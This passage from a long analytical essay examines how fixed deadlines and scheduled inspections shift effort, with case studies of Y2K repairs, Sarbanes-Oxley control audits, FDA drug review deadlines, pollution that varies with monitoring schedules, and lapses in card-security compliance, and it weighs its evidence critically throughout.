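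American officials had also expected more trouble abroad. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* calls the low level of disruption there "somewhat surprising". Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said many people overseas had been too embarrassed to mention their problems, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. But people who could hide a failure had probably dealt with it quickly, which supports Quiggin's case for fixing minor systems after they broke.

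Waiting for a system to fail before fixing it works only if someone notices the failure. That makes it reasonable for a bus ticket machine that might jam, but not for a medical system that might give plausible wrong answers. From January 2000, a computer system used in nine British hospitals miscalculated the ages of pregnant women. More than 150 women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing. The error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual number of babies had the condition.

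Both sides wanted thorough repairs to critical systems, but they disagree about the work done on everything else. In *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin recalls sitting on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports. It had no systems that depended on dates, yet the official advice extended to checking its microwave ovens. Air Force staff told the National Academies that people interpreted "due diligence" as a duty to check almost anything that anyone mentioned. One of them blamed political pressure for "looking at everything as opposed to looking at the really important things".

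Quiggin attributes the excess to how managers expected to be blamed. A manager who chose to wait would gain little if nothing broke and could face a lawsuit if something did. A manager who ordered a full repair was safe either way, since a January without failures would look like success. Like the manager in the staffing example who bears the full consequences of lateness, these managers could make a choice that was reasonable for themselves but bad for their organisation.

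Nobody has carried out a full evaluation. In January 2000, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the government had not wasted the $8 billion it spent on repairs. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that the subcommittee had not looked for waste, and that it took heavy spending by companies as a sign that the money was needed. The companies' spending is weak evidence if they were acting out of the same fear of blame.

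The repairs to critical systems were probably worth the delay to other projects, given the faults that testers found in reactors, ships and payment systems. The checks on microwave ovens and other minor equipment are the most likely examples of misplaced effort, especially where they took technicians away from maintaining more important systems. How much of the total these checks made up is still unknown.

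### How much lasted

GAO reports that 21% of the main agencies' critical systems were ready in May 1997, and 99.9% in December 1999. Close oversight helped. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years, and one subcommittee graded the agencies on public report cards. Officials at the Department of Energy said the grades got senior managers' attention.

The repairs also left agencies with better ways of running their computers. Before Y2K, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its technology, according to the head of the president's Y2K council. By September 2000, many agencies had one, along with stricter control over software changes, reusable test plans, independent reviews and contingency plans. When a file transfer failed after the date change in a system that tracks nuclear material at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, staff followed their new contingency plan and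 moved the data on magnetic tape.

There is less evidence on whether agencies kept these habits. The Senate's special committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, which was reasonable because its work was over. The National Academies noticed strong pressure in the Air Force to return to business as usual. In September 2000, GAO wrote that the government had not kept up the same focused leadership. Recent audits had also found serious security weaknesses at 24 of the largest agencies, including weak or missing plans for keeping services running. GAO had just listed contingency planning among the gains, so at best it had spread unevenly.

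GAO had also asked Congress to consider creating a chief information officer for the whole government, partly to preserve the attention that Y2K had attracted. According to an update on the web page for GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a December 2002 law largely met this request, and the new office opened in April 2003, more than three years after the date change. The existence of the office doesn't show that agencies kept their inventories up to date.

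Companies may have gained more. The National Academies cite a 2006 *Management Science* article which found that firms that invested heavily in technology before 2000 were better placed to do business online afterwards. But firms already keen on technology might have both spent more and moved online sooner, regardless of Y2K.

At the hearing in January 2000, witnesses called for an effort on the scale of Y2K to protect government computers from attack. The White House budget office later doubted that the same approach would work. It told GAO that Y2K was a finite problem with a fixed deadline, and therefore much simpler than security, where the threat keeps changing. Y2K suited a deadline about as well as any safety task could, because everyone knew the fault, testers could reproduce it by changing a clock, and most repairs were finished once a system passed. The coming change of encryption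 standards at AI companies has some of the same features, but security teams have no similar way to test for next year's attacks.

Agencies and companies put off other work even though the task was so suitable and they had years of warning and billions in emergency money. They could return to that work in 2000 because the deadline would not recur. A yearly deadline, by contrast, diverts auditors from other work again each year.

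## Sarbanes-Oxley and a date that returns every year

Most companies whose shares trade in the United States must report each year on whether their financial controls work. Congress imposed this duty in section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron and WorldCom. Much of the work went to internal auditors, the employees who check a company's operations for its managers and board. They also look at risks outside the accounts, such as weak computer security, and many said section 404 left them too little time for this.

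### The yearly report and the quarterly certificate

Internal controls over financial reporting are the routines that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as having one employee approve a payment and another record it. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess these controls and publish the result, and section 404(b) adds a report by an independent auditor. The *Study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 Section 404* (2009), by economists at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, sets out these requirements and who must meet them. Companies generally need the auditor's report if their publicly held shares are worth at least $75 million.

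The result is a pass or a fail. Under *Auditing Standard 5*, a single material weakness means that a company's controls are not effective. A material weakness is a fault in the controls that could let a significant error into the published accounts. The standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work.

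SEC rules require management to assess the controls as they stand on the last day of the fiscal year, and the auditor reports on them as of the same date. This as-of date recurs every year.

Section 302, by contrast, has required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' controls every quarter since August 2002, and no auditor checks these certifications. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 4* notes that companies must also disclose any change during the quarter that materially affects their controls, including the repair of a weakness. In principle, investors should hear about a problem within months, even if the company fixes it before the yearly report.

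The SEC's *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* points out that companies have had a duty to keep sound controls since Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act in 1977, so neither section created that duty. The SEC's economists say some companies may have neglected it, in which case part of their spending on section 404 was "deferred maintenance". If so, those companies did work because of a yearly deadline that they had not done in 25 years under a duty with no deadline.

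### Repairs made before the last day

Suppose a company's fiscal year ends on 31 December. Its stock records become unreliable in February, and it fixes the problem in October. It can still describe its controls as effective in its yearly report, although they were weak for eight months. A second company has sound controls until its only qualified accountant resigns in December. It may have to report a material weakness that has existed for only a few weeks.

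Auditors limit last-minute repairs to some extent. The first auditing standard required them to test a control over a long enough period to tell whether it was working at year-end, according to a letter from the Institute of Internal Auditors (2005) to the SEC. If staff carry out a check once a month and management repairs it on 20 December, the auditor has almost nothing to test. The practical deadline for a repair is therefore some time before year-end, and earlier for controls that staff use less often.

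*Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures* (Belina, 2018) compares quarterly and yearly disclosures of internal control weaknesses from 2004 to 2016. It leaves out companies that had reported a weakness in either of the previous two years, so it mostly concerns new problems. In 578 cases, a larger company disclosed a weakness in a quarterly certificate. The yearly report was clean in 325 of these cases (56%), and the company still had a weakness in the other 253.

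The approaching date gave managers a reason to repair faults quickly, which protected investors from then on. But anyone who read only those 325 clean yearly reports would not have known that the controls had been weak for part of the year.

Companies often gave no warning in their quarterly certificates. Larger companies reported 1,146 weaknesses at year-end, and in 893 of those cases (78%) they had disclosed no weakness in the earlier quarters. Hermanson and Ye (2009), in *Why Do Some Accelerated Filers ... Provide Early Warning under Section 302?*, had found a similar pattern in the first year of reporting, when only 27% of 451 companies with a weakness had warned investors. Belina argues that inexperience can't be the reason, since the problem was no smaller over the longer period.

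Auditors may have found most of these weaknesses during their year-end work. Smaller companies don't need an auditor's report on their controls, yet they failed to warn in 77% of cases, almost the same share. Auditors could still have found the weaknesses at these companies, because they check the annual accounts. Belina found that unannounced weaknesses at small companies were more likely to involve large or numerous year-end corrections.

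Some managers may have known about a weakness and hoped to fix it in time. On the First Reference blog, someone who wrote a management guide to section 404 describes this. Staff find a fault that will count as a material weakness unless it is fixed and retested before year-end, but the executives still certify that the controls are adequate. Hermanson and Ye also found that companies were less likely to warn investors if they later raised money by selling shares. If such silence is common, companies fixed many more weaknesses during the year than Belina could count.

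A quick repair may fail. Imdieke (2016), in *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses*, followed 1,606 cases in which a company reported a weakness and then received a clean report. In up to 18.5% of them, the company later had to correct its accounts for the year of the supposed repair or one of the next three. Repairs were 10.3% less likely to fail when companies waited until the next annual report to announce them.

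Imdieke later extended the research to filings up to 2018. According to Mendoza College of Business' *Time Is on Management's Side, Study Shows*, he again found more failures among repairs that companies declared complete in under a year. He allowed for financial distress in his 2016 analysis because it also made failure more likely. But a company that announces a repair too early may be careless in other ways his data didn't capture, so haste may not be the only cause.

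PCAOB inspectors found an extreme example in 2011, which Imdieke quotes. The accounting firm Ernst & Young had accepted that a client had repaired certain faults before year-end, although the repairs it cited "consisted of future actions". PCAOB's *AS 6115* allows a company to pay an auditor to confirm a repair between year-ends but does not require it.

### Time taken from other audits

Internal auditors were short of time even before the first reports. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, described a survey of 200 internal auditors by the Institute of Internal Auditors and the firm Jefferson Wells. Only two said their companies had finished preparing, although the SEC had already postponed the deadline twice. Nearly a third spent 70% to 100% of their working time on Sarbanes-Oxley work.

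The Institute of Internal Auditors told the SEC in its March 2005 letter that many audit departments had met the first deadline by "shifting some of their work away from other priorities". It doubted that companies could keep this up. After the second year, the institute surveyed chief audit executives, sending 1,365 invitations and receiving 131 responses (Institute of Internal Auditors, 2006). Its published percentages are out of all 131 respondents, including those who skipped the question concerned.

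| What respondents reported | Number | Share of all 131 | Share of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit spent over half of its resources on section 404 | 63 | 48% | 56% |
| Section 404 drew resources from areas of high to moderate risk, where audits would have been worth more | 79 | 60% | 63% |
| Section 404 made financial controls more reliable | 99 | 76% | 79% |

The second row is unusual evidence for a study of displacement, because respondents compared the value of the work they did with the value of the work they gave up. But this was their opinion, and nobody checked whether the unaudited areas had suffered more fraud, accidents or computer failures than before.

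The response rate was just under 10%, so the survey is weak evidence of how common the problem was. The share of those invited whom section 404 had diverted could be anywhere from 6%, if it had diverted none of the people who did not reply, to 96%, if it had diverted all of them. People with a grievance had more reason to answer, while those with the heaviest workloads may not have had time.

Respondents also had an interest in the result. The institute used the survey to argue that external auditors should rely more on internal auditors' work, and that companies should have given audit departments extra resources instead of diverting existing staff. A chief audit executive who wanted a larger budget would gain from reporting that important risks had gone unchecked. Respondents' good opinion of the new controls may also be biased, since internal auditors had done much of the work on them.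 But the report of unchecked risks counts against the law while the good opinion of the controls counts in its favour, and at least 47 of the 131 respondents must have given both answers.

Of the 121 respondents who answered for the first year, 81 thought more than a quarter of their own company's documentation and testing had been unnecessary. For the second year, 42 of 127 thought so. This is the clearest sign of distortion in the survey, because the unnecessary work had little value to make up for the audits that staff gave up.

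Much of the waste probably arose because managers wanted to get through the first deadline. Of 128 respondents, 95 said their company's aim in the first year was to do the basics needed to pass and leave any long-term plan for later. A year later, only 38 of 127 said so. Fear of blame also played a part, much as it did in the Year 2000 repairs. Several respondents complained that external auditors tested minor controls because they feared a bad PCAOB inspection.

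### Whether the other audits came back

Companies expected the pressure to ease quickly. Journal of Accountancy's *Internal Audit* (2006) reports that in a 2005 survey by the consultancy Protiviti, 38% of companies had spent three-quarters of their internal audit time on compliance in the first year, but only 7% expected to do so in the second. This now looks optimistic. In the institute's spring 2006 survey, 36 of the 113 who answered put the share above 75%, though the question didn't specify a year and the two surveys reached different people.

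Protiviti asked again between October 2006 and January 2007, when the first companies were in their third year of reporting. It called a return to ordinary audits "rebalancing". PropertyCasualty360 reports that 24% of companies had rebalanced, up from one in ten in 2005 according to the Risk.net article *US internal audit focus moving off Sox, says survey*. Of the companies that began to rebalance, 45% managed it within a year. They did so mainly by testing fewer controls and moving work to other departments, and relied less on hiring. Protiviti sells internal audit services, so it could gain from telling companies that they needed more ordinary audits.

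In 2007, regulators reduced the work. *Auditing Standard 5* replaced a stricter standard from 2004, and the SEC issued guidance for management. Both encouraged auditors and managers to start with the largest risks to the accounts and spend less time on routine controls. The SEC's economists later surveyed companies, and about 35% responded, compared with about 5% in most earlier surveys on section 404. Among companies that needed an auditor's report, the average yearly cost of compliance fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, and they expected it to be $2.03 million the year after.

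Some of this saving came from experience. Companies had already written down how their controls worked, so they only had to record changes, and some auditors told the SEC that this mattered more than the new rules. Companies reporting for the first time are a better test of the rules, because they had no experience of their own. The SEC cites research by Kinney and Shepardson, which found that these companies' audit fees rose by an average of 114% in 2004, 100% in 2005 and 91% in 2006, but by only 54% in 2007. The smaller rise in 2007 suggests that the new standard held fees down, although auditors were also more practised by then. The SEC's own survey found no statistically significant fall in average total costs for first-time companies, so the rule change may have saved them less than the audit fees suggest.

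Staff time was the largest part of the cost. The economists did not ask whether these hours came from idle staff, new employees or people with other work to do, so their findings do not show how much other work was displaced. In Protiviti's *2011 Sarbanes-Oxley Compliance Survey*, internal audit still had the main responsibility for compliance at most organisations. But respondents listed having more time for ordinary audits among the main benefits they had gained from compliance, which suggests that section 404 was no longer taking up most of their departments' time.

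Most of the displacement therefore came from setting up the new work, which took years. About three-quarters of companies had not returned to their usual mix of audits by early 2007. After that, each year-end still took some staff time, but less. Whether other audits still suffered depended on how many people each company employed, and no survey measured this. Reducing the work took a change in the rules as well as practice.

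Reducing the work had risks too. Imdieke cites DeFond and Lennox's finding that auditors failed to test controls adequately in 17% of the audits PCAOB inspectors examined. He adds that, from 2011, inspectors criticised each of the six largest accounting firms for not properly testing repairs. SEC staff said in 2015 that some of these findings might reflect faults in companies' own controls and assessments, according to Deloitte's *3.6 Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*.

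Another warning comes from companies that later had to correct their accounts, since a correction usually suggests that a control had failed. Rice and Weber found that the share of these companies reporting a weakness when they first published the faulty accounts fell from 35% in 2004 to less than 15% in 2009. Rice, Weber and Wu later studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts up to the end of 2010. Global Compliance News reports that only 134 of them had disclosed a weakness before announcing the correction.

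These figures make it hard to read a falling number of reported weaknesses as good news. Governance Intelligence's *Control issues* cites a count by the credit rating agency Moody's in which the number of companies reporting weaknesses fell from 117 in the first year to 75 in the second. Controls may have improved, or companies and auditors may have looked less hard. Some investors and lenders interviewed by the SEC believed that much of the benefit came from a "fresh look" at the controls, and that this happened only when a company first applied the law. But most saw no decline in the benefits, and nobody has shown that the lighter standard caused the failures inspectors found.

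The reports that do disclose a weakness appear to be useful. The American Accounting Association (2017) described a study that found that material weaknesses in auditors' reports gave early warning of fraud. In the SEC's survey, 73% of respondents said section 404 had improved their company's controls, though most of those who answered an optional question thought it cost more than it was worth.

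### Small companies and a moving start date

The SEC originally told small companies to begin reporting for fiscal years ending on or after 15 April 2005, then extended the deadline several times. Management reports began at the end of 2007, after the lighter rules were in place. The auditor's report never became compulsory for small companies, because Congress permanently exempted them from it in the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010.

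Companies that prepared early were at a disadvantage. The SEC's economists asked small companies why they had reported compliance costs from before their start date, and the companies replied that they had begun work before the SEC announced an extension. Companies that had waited could use the 2007 guidance from the beginning.

A company that has seen several postponements has reason to wait for another. Suppose preparing now costs 10, preparing in a rush costs 15, and waiting costs nothing if the date moves again. Waiting is cheaper if the chance that the date holds is below two-thirds. Now suppose better controls are worth 4 to the company whatever the law requires. The net costs fall to 6 for preparing now and 11 for rushing, so waiting is cheaper only if that chance is below about 55%. Postponement should therefore most discourage preparation that has no use except to satisfy the rule.

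Many small companies prepared anyway. In late 2010 and early 2011, Protiviti asked them how ready they had been for the auditor's report when Congress exempted them from it. Of those that answered, 56% said they had been "very prepared" and 29% somewhat prepared. Only about 70 of the survey's respondents came from small companies, and companies that answer a survey on compliance may be more diligent than most. They were also recalling their readiness for a requirement that no longer applied to them.

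About 61% of these exempt companies reported no significant saving in internal costs, perhaps because they had already done the work or still needed it for management's own report. The main saving was probably in audit fees, since 55% thought the auditor's report would have raised them by at least 10%. The work they did to prepare for the cancelled date was not necessarily wasted, because they still had a duty to keep sound controls.

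The loss to investors is less clear. In Belina's data, 9.9% of small companies' yearly reports disclosed a new weakness, compared with 3.9% for larger companies. Small companies have fewer accountants and would probably have more weaknesses with or without an auditor's report, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the exemption. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (Federal Register, 2020), which extended the exemption to more companies, lists undetected weaknesses, corrected accounts and fraud among the possible drawbacks.

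## Rushed decisions and effort timed to inspections

A company that repairs its financial controls shortly before Sarbanes-Oxley's year-end date may do the work badly because it is in a hurry, or do it well and then let the controls lapse until the following year. Both count as bunching, but they need different remedies. More time or more staff should improve rushed work. Extra time won't stop controls from lapsing between checks, because a shortage of time didn't cause the lapse.

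The most careful measurements of rushed decisions come from US drug reviews. The best evidence on effort timed to inspections comes from air pollution, because satellites measured the air on days when the official monitors were off.

### The drug review clock

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines can go on sale in the United States. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying fees to fund more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter and colleagues explain that this "review clock" starts when a company submits an application. The FDA then has six months if the drug has priority, meaning it treats a disease with no satisfactory alternative or improves significantly on existing drugs. For other new drugs, the limit was 12 months at first and 10 months after 1997.

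The FDA has to meet the deadline for nine in ten applications or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. Such fees paid for about half of the $680 million the agency expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

An application that has missed its deadline can no longer count towards the target, however quickly the FDA finishes it. Suppose a reviewer has one drug due in two weeks and another that is already a month late. The target gives the reviewer a reason to work on the first, even if patients need the second more.

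Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already. They report that for priority drugs with a six-month deadline, the hazard was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen nearly twelvefold.

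The paper's numbers suggest a slightly different reading. For each month, the paper gives one ratio for the period before the deadlines existed and another for the period after, and the two always multiply to about 1. In month six, they are 0.057 and 17.479. This would happen if each ratio compared one period with the other. On that reading, the hazard in month six rose to about 17 times its earlier level while the hazard in month four only doubled, and the figure of eight is the first increase divided by the second. On either reading, approvals shifted strongly towards the deadline.

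The results for other drugs also suggest that the deadline was the cause. Approvals clustered in month 12 while the limit was 12 months, and in month 10 after the limit changed to 10. Neither month had stood out before 1992. However, the fall in approvals after month 10 was not statistically significant, so the pattern is less clear after the deadline than before it.

The study covers only drugs that the FDA approved, so it can't show how often the agency met a deadline by refusing an application at the last minute. Carpenter and colleagues say such a refusal often just returns the work to the company.

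### Safety problems after approval

Carpenter and colleagues tested whether approvals close to the deadline were worse decisions. Among 337 drugs approved under the deadlines, they compared those that the FDA approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. They looked for signs that the FDA had missed something. The two most serious signs were a new "black-box" warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label, and withdrawal from the market for safety reasons.

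Deadline approvals had a reported odds ratio of 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another, where the odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

The paper describes these odds ratios as how many times more likely the event was, which overstates the difference. If 5% of other drugs receive a black-box warning, their odds are 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 3.27 gives odds of 0.172 for deadline drugs, which is a chance of 0.172 / 1.172 = 14.7%. A warning is then 2.9 times as likely, which is close to 3.27 because warnings are rare. If 20% of other drugs received one, the same odds ratio would imply 45% for deadline drugs, only a little over twice the rate.

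Both estimates are also very uncertain. The paper's standard errors imply 95% ranges of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Deadline drugs also had significantly more safety alerts. Companies stopped selling some versions of them slightly more often, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

This continued an argument that began in March 2008, when Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a similar finding in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The FDA replied that they had made mistakes and that its own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many more. He released his data with corrected figures, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* also gives a version of the data that he extended to 2007.

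| Version of the 2008 figures | Deadline drugs with a severe problem | Other drugs with a severe problem | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 4.7 |
| Corrected, 1993 to 2005 | 15% | 5% | 3.0 |
| Extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.1 |

The difference remained after each revision but became smaller, and it depends on few drugs. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 of 88 deadline drugs and 11 of 226 others. If three of those 13 belonged in the other group, the ratio would fall from 3 to just under 2.

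The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had answered the first study, later joined Schick and Lanthier in replying to the 2012 paper in *Time Enough for Safety*. They say the 2012 paper has several clear data errors and leaves out obvious confounding variables, which are factors that could affect both the timing of an approval and the drug's later safety. When they corrected the data and added such factors, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

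One possible confounder is how hard a drug is to assess. A drug with a worrying side effect may take reviewers the full six months, and the same side effect may lead to a severe warning later. Carpenter and colleagues allowed for the disease, the drug's priority, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease, the company's experience and the year of application, but none of these measures the difficulty of a particular application. They also compared deadline approvals with drugs approved at the same point in a review before the deadlines existed, and reached the same conclusion. This comparison partly addresses the problem, because difficult drugs would have taken a long time in both periods. But the periods differ in other ways, including how well doctors and regulators detect side effects.

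The comment's criticism applies only to the link with safety, so the evidence that the FDA moved its approvals towards deadlines still stands. The link with safety is plausible but unproven. The result lost significance when other researchers cleaned the data, which makes it a weak basis for policy, although with so few severe problems even a real effect could easily fail to reach significance. If haste does cause harm, the twofold difference in the extended figures is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the odds ratio of 6.92 for withdrawals.

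Evidence about how the FDA works makes it more plausible that deadlines cause some harm. Reviewers usually settle the wording of a drug's label at the end of a review, and in a 2003 government survey FDA staff worried about rushing this stage. Carpenter and colleagues found that the agency consulted committees of outside experts less often after deadlines began. It may also have consulted them less often for drugs approved close to their deadlines, but this difference was significant in only one of their two analyses.

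A rushed label would explain a later warning without implying that the FDA should have refused the drug. In that case, patients who took the drug before the warning lacked information, and the remedy is to write labels more carefully, not to review everything more slowly. Carpenter himself said it was impossible to point to any single drug and say that two more months would have made the difference, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. He thought Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on a large increase in full-time staff.

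The deadlines also had benefits. Patient groups had campaigned for faster reviews because people were waiting for treatment, and a drug that arrives six months sooner can save lives. Even if haste caused all of the corrected difference, it would add about 10 severe problems for every 100 deadline approvals. Whether that is too many depends on how much patients gained from getting all 100 drugs sooner.

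### Cleaner air on the days that count

Under the Clean Air Act, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits the concentration of particulate matter, the tiny particles in polluted air. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face tougher permits and more inspections, and its state can lose road funding. State and local agencies run the monitors used to determine whether a county exceeds the limit.

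Many of the monitors collect particles on a filter, which a technician has to fetch and send to a laboratory. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample only once every six days. In 1993, this cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA published each year's sampling dates in advance, so anyone could look up when the monitors would run.

In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite data to check whether the air differed on the other five days. A NASA satellite passes over the United States at about 10.30 each morning and measures how much the sunlight is dimmed by particles in the air. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013. Weather, traffic and factory shifts don't follow a six-day cycle, so any regular difference probably came from the monitoring schedule.

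Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, a small gap about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was much larger in counties in danger of breaking the limit. It was more than 7% when a county's average pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and there was no gap when that average had been far below it.

Several checks support the schedule as the explanation for the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that sampled every day, or around more than 800 monitors for other hazardous pollutants, most of which followed the same six-day schedule but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites where the monitor later closed, the gap was 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared afterwards.

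When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have been running and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had therefore been cutting emissions on monitored days without raising them later in the week to compensate, so people benefited from one cleaner day in six.

Monitoring only one day in six does harm because officials use the measurements to decide whether a county must clean its air. Suppose the air around a monitor contains 14.5 micrograms of particles per cubic metre on the monitored day and 7% more, or 15.5, on the other five. The official average is 14.5, which is within the annual limit of 15 then in force. The true average is (14.5 + 5 × 15.5) / 6 = 15.3, which is over the limit. Because officials use the lower figure, the county avoids measures that would have cleaned the air every day. This example assumes a 7% gap all year, but Zou found a gap that large only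 after months of high pollution.

It is harder to say who was responsible. One factory can't do much to change the air across a county, and factories rarely see the previous month's readings soon enough to know when a county is near the limit. Local governments do see them, and they bear some of the penalties. When they expect bad air, many also issue "Action Day" warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings in areas covering about half of the US population. They were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, which suggests the schedule influenced about 100 of them.

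The extra warnings on monitored days are difficult to explain by health alone, since the air was no more dangerous on those days. Warnings can also lower the readings by reducing traffic, which Zou found fell by 1.5% to 3%. Local officials did have other reasons to issue warnings, and a warning on a bad day protects people's health whether or not a monitor is running.

Industry probably played a part too. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which run at only about 60% of their capacity and can easily move work to another day. Power stations produce more pollution, but many run around the clock, and stopping them one day in six would be expensive. Zou has no records of a factory changing its schedule or an official asking it to, so this part of the explanation is an inference from where the gaps occurred.

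None of this work was rushed. A plant that shuts a furnace on monitored days may run it well on every other day, and a longer interval between samples would only give it more days to pollute. Sampling more often seemed to help. Around sites that sampled every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, which was not statistically significant, although a gap did appear at those far from any daily monitor.

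### A second look by the EPA's inspector general

The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, repeated the comparison with newer data in *Evaluation of the EPA’s Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). It used daily pollution estimates that combine satellite data, monitor readings and weather. Across 1,187 sites from 2014 to 2020, pollution was about 9% higher when monitors on a three-day schedule were off, and about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, for example because of maintenance. The result for the six-day schedule was inconclusive.

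The inspector general also tested sites one by one. Of 423 sites that didn't sample every day, 151 (36%) had significantly worse air on days they didn't sample, and only 17 had significantly better air. If these differences were due to chance, the two numbers should have been similar, as they were among sites that sampled daily (22 worse and 24 better). Of the 173 sites with significantly worse air across both groups, 31 would go from meeting the current limit to exceeding it if officials took the gap into account.

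These figures are larger than Zou's, but they come from a weaker method. The calculation behind the 4% and 9% averages accounted only for whether the monitor was on. It didn't adjust for season, location or weather, or exclude wildfires. The pollution estimates also relied partly on the monitors' own readings, so a gap could appear just because there was less information on unmonitored days. Zou's method had better checks, and it found almost no gap at sites with a three-day schedule and none at daily sites. The newer report is therefore useful for choosing sites to investigate, but 9% is not a reliable estimate of how much pollution people hide.

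The inspector general did not claim to have found deliberate wrongdoing at any site. The EPA disputed even the more limited findings, saying its own analyses did not support them, but did not share those analyses with the inspector general. Industry representatives had told the EPA that following the schedule would not be worth the cost. However, the report describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes and, according to a news organisation, used them to adjust its emissions. Oklahoma withdrew similar access from another of the company's plants after the same kind of allegation.

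A local agency can also produce a gap without any change in pollution, by switching off a monitor for maintenance on a day when it expects bad air. In 2022, EPA staff compared missing readings with pollution levels. Nationally, they did not find more data missing on high-pollution days than on other days, but they did at 79 of 1,343 particle monitoring sites. The inspector general found no improper timing of maintenance. It would be difficult to detect, because an EPA audit of the San Francisco area examined about 20 readings, while the area's agency submits an estimated 446,000 for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers.

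In December 2024, the EPA stopped publishing the schedule and began giving it only to those who needed it. This makes it harder for a factory to plan around the dates, but not for the local agencies, which still have them. The EPA also promised to have a tool for spotting suspicious sites by 30 January 2026.

Continuous monitors may solve more of the problem. They need no filters or laboratory work, and by January 2025 they cost about $22,000 a year to run and maintain, compared with $41,000 for filter-based monitors. The share of sites that sample only on some days fell from 58% in 2014 to 20% in 2023. Most sites therefore no longer have a reason to measure pollution on only a few days known in advance.

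### Card security between yearly checks

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a set of 12 requirements for protecting card data. They must comply all year but usually have to prove it only once a year. Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security assessments, publishes reports on how many are still compliant when assessors look between these yearly checks.

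Digital Transactions reported that 80% of companies in Verizon's 2015 report failed this interim assessment. The 20% that passed was up from 11% in the 2014 report and 7.5% in 2013. The pass rate reached 55.4% in 2016, then fell for three consecutive years to 27.9% in 2019, according to Security Management's *Payment Problems*. The newest figure, from Verizon (2022), is 43.4% for 2020.

Verizon blames part of the problem on timing. It found that most companies tend to upgrade their security only when the yearly check is approaching, according to a summary in Entrepreneur. This can leave long gaps in protection even when the upgrades are good. If new weaknesses appear evenly through the year and a company repairs them only just before the check, the average weakness stays open for six months, and a thief who finds one in the second month has ten months to use it.

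For the same reason, gaps can matter more in card security than in air pollution. The harm from dirty air depends largely on how much people breathe over the years, so one bad day adds little. But in a single week without a working control, someone could steal every card number a company stores.

But Verizon's figures don't show how much of the failure is due to the yearly check. The check stayed yearly while the share of compliant companies rose from 7.5% to 55.4% and then halved, so something else must have changed, such as the standard, the companies in the sample or the effort they made. A company may also fail because it installed a new system or lost an experienced employee, which could happen under any schedule.

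The sample is another weakness. The 2019 figure came from 334 compliance reports, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*, and the companies weren't chosen at random. DeCarlo's *Verizon's 2022 Payment Security Report Shed Light on Progress and Challenges* (2022) explains that Verizon combined its own assessors' data with data from four other sources for the 2020 figure. The council that writes the standard can't confirm the results, and its chief technology officer said in PCI Security Standards Council's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018) that it had no view of them.

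Verizon has a commercial reason to highlight failure. In promotional material for its 2024 report, it describes itself as the longest-running provider of consulting and assessments for this standard (Verizon, 2024). However, it published the improvements of 2013 to 2016 and 2020 as well as the declines. Still, its figures are better evidence that lapses are common among companies that assessors visit than of the exact share of companies with lapses across the whole economy.

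Full compliance is also a strict test, because a company fails if a single control is missing. The 334 reports for 2019 covered 68,992 controls, or about 207 each. If each control independently had a 0.6% chance of lapsing, the chance that all 207 were still working would be 0.994^207, or about 29%, which is close to the actual result for 2019.

The real companies were in worse condition than that. Verizon also publishes a "control gap", the share of required controls that were missing, which fell from 7.7% in 2019 to 4.0% in 2020. At 7.7%, a company required to have 207 controls would be missing about 16. Since more than a quarter of companies were missing none, the rest must have been missing about 22 on average. The danger depended on which controls were missing, since an out-of-date policy document exposes far less than an unprotected database.

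## What lasted after the GDPR deadline

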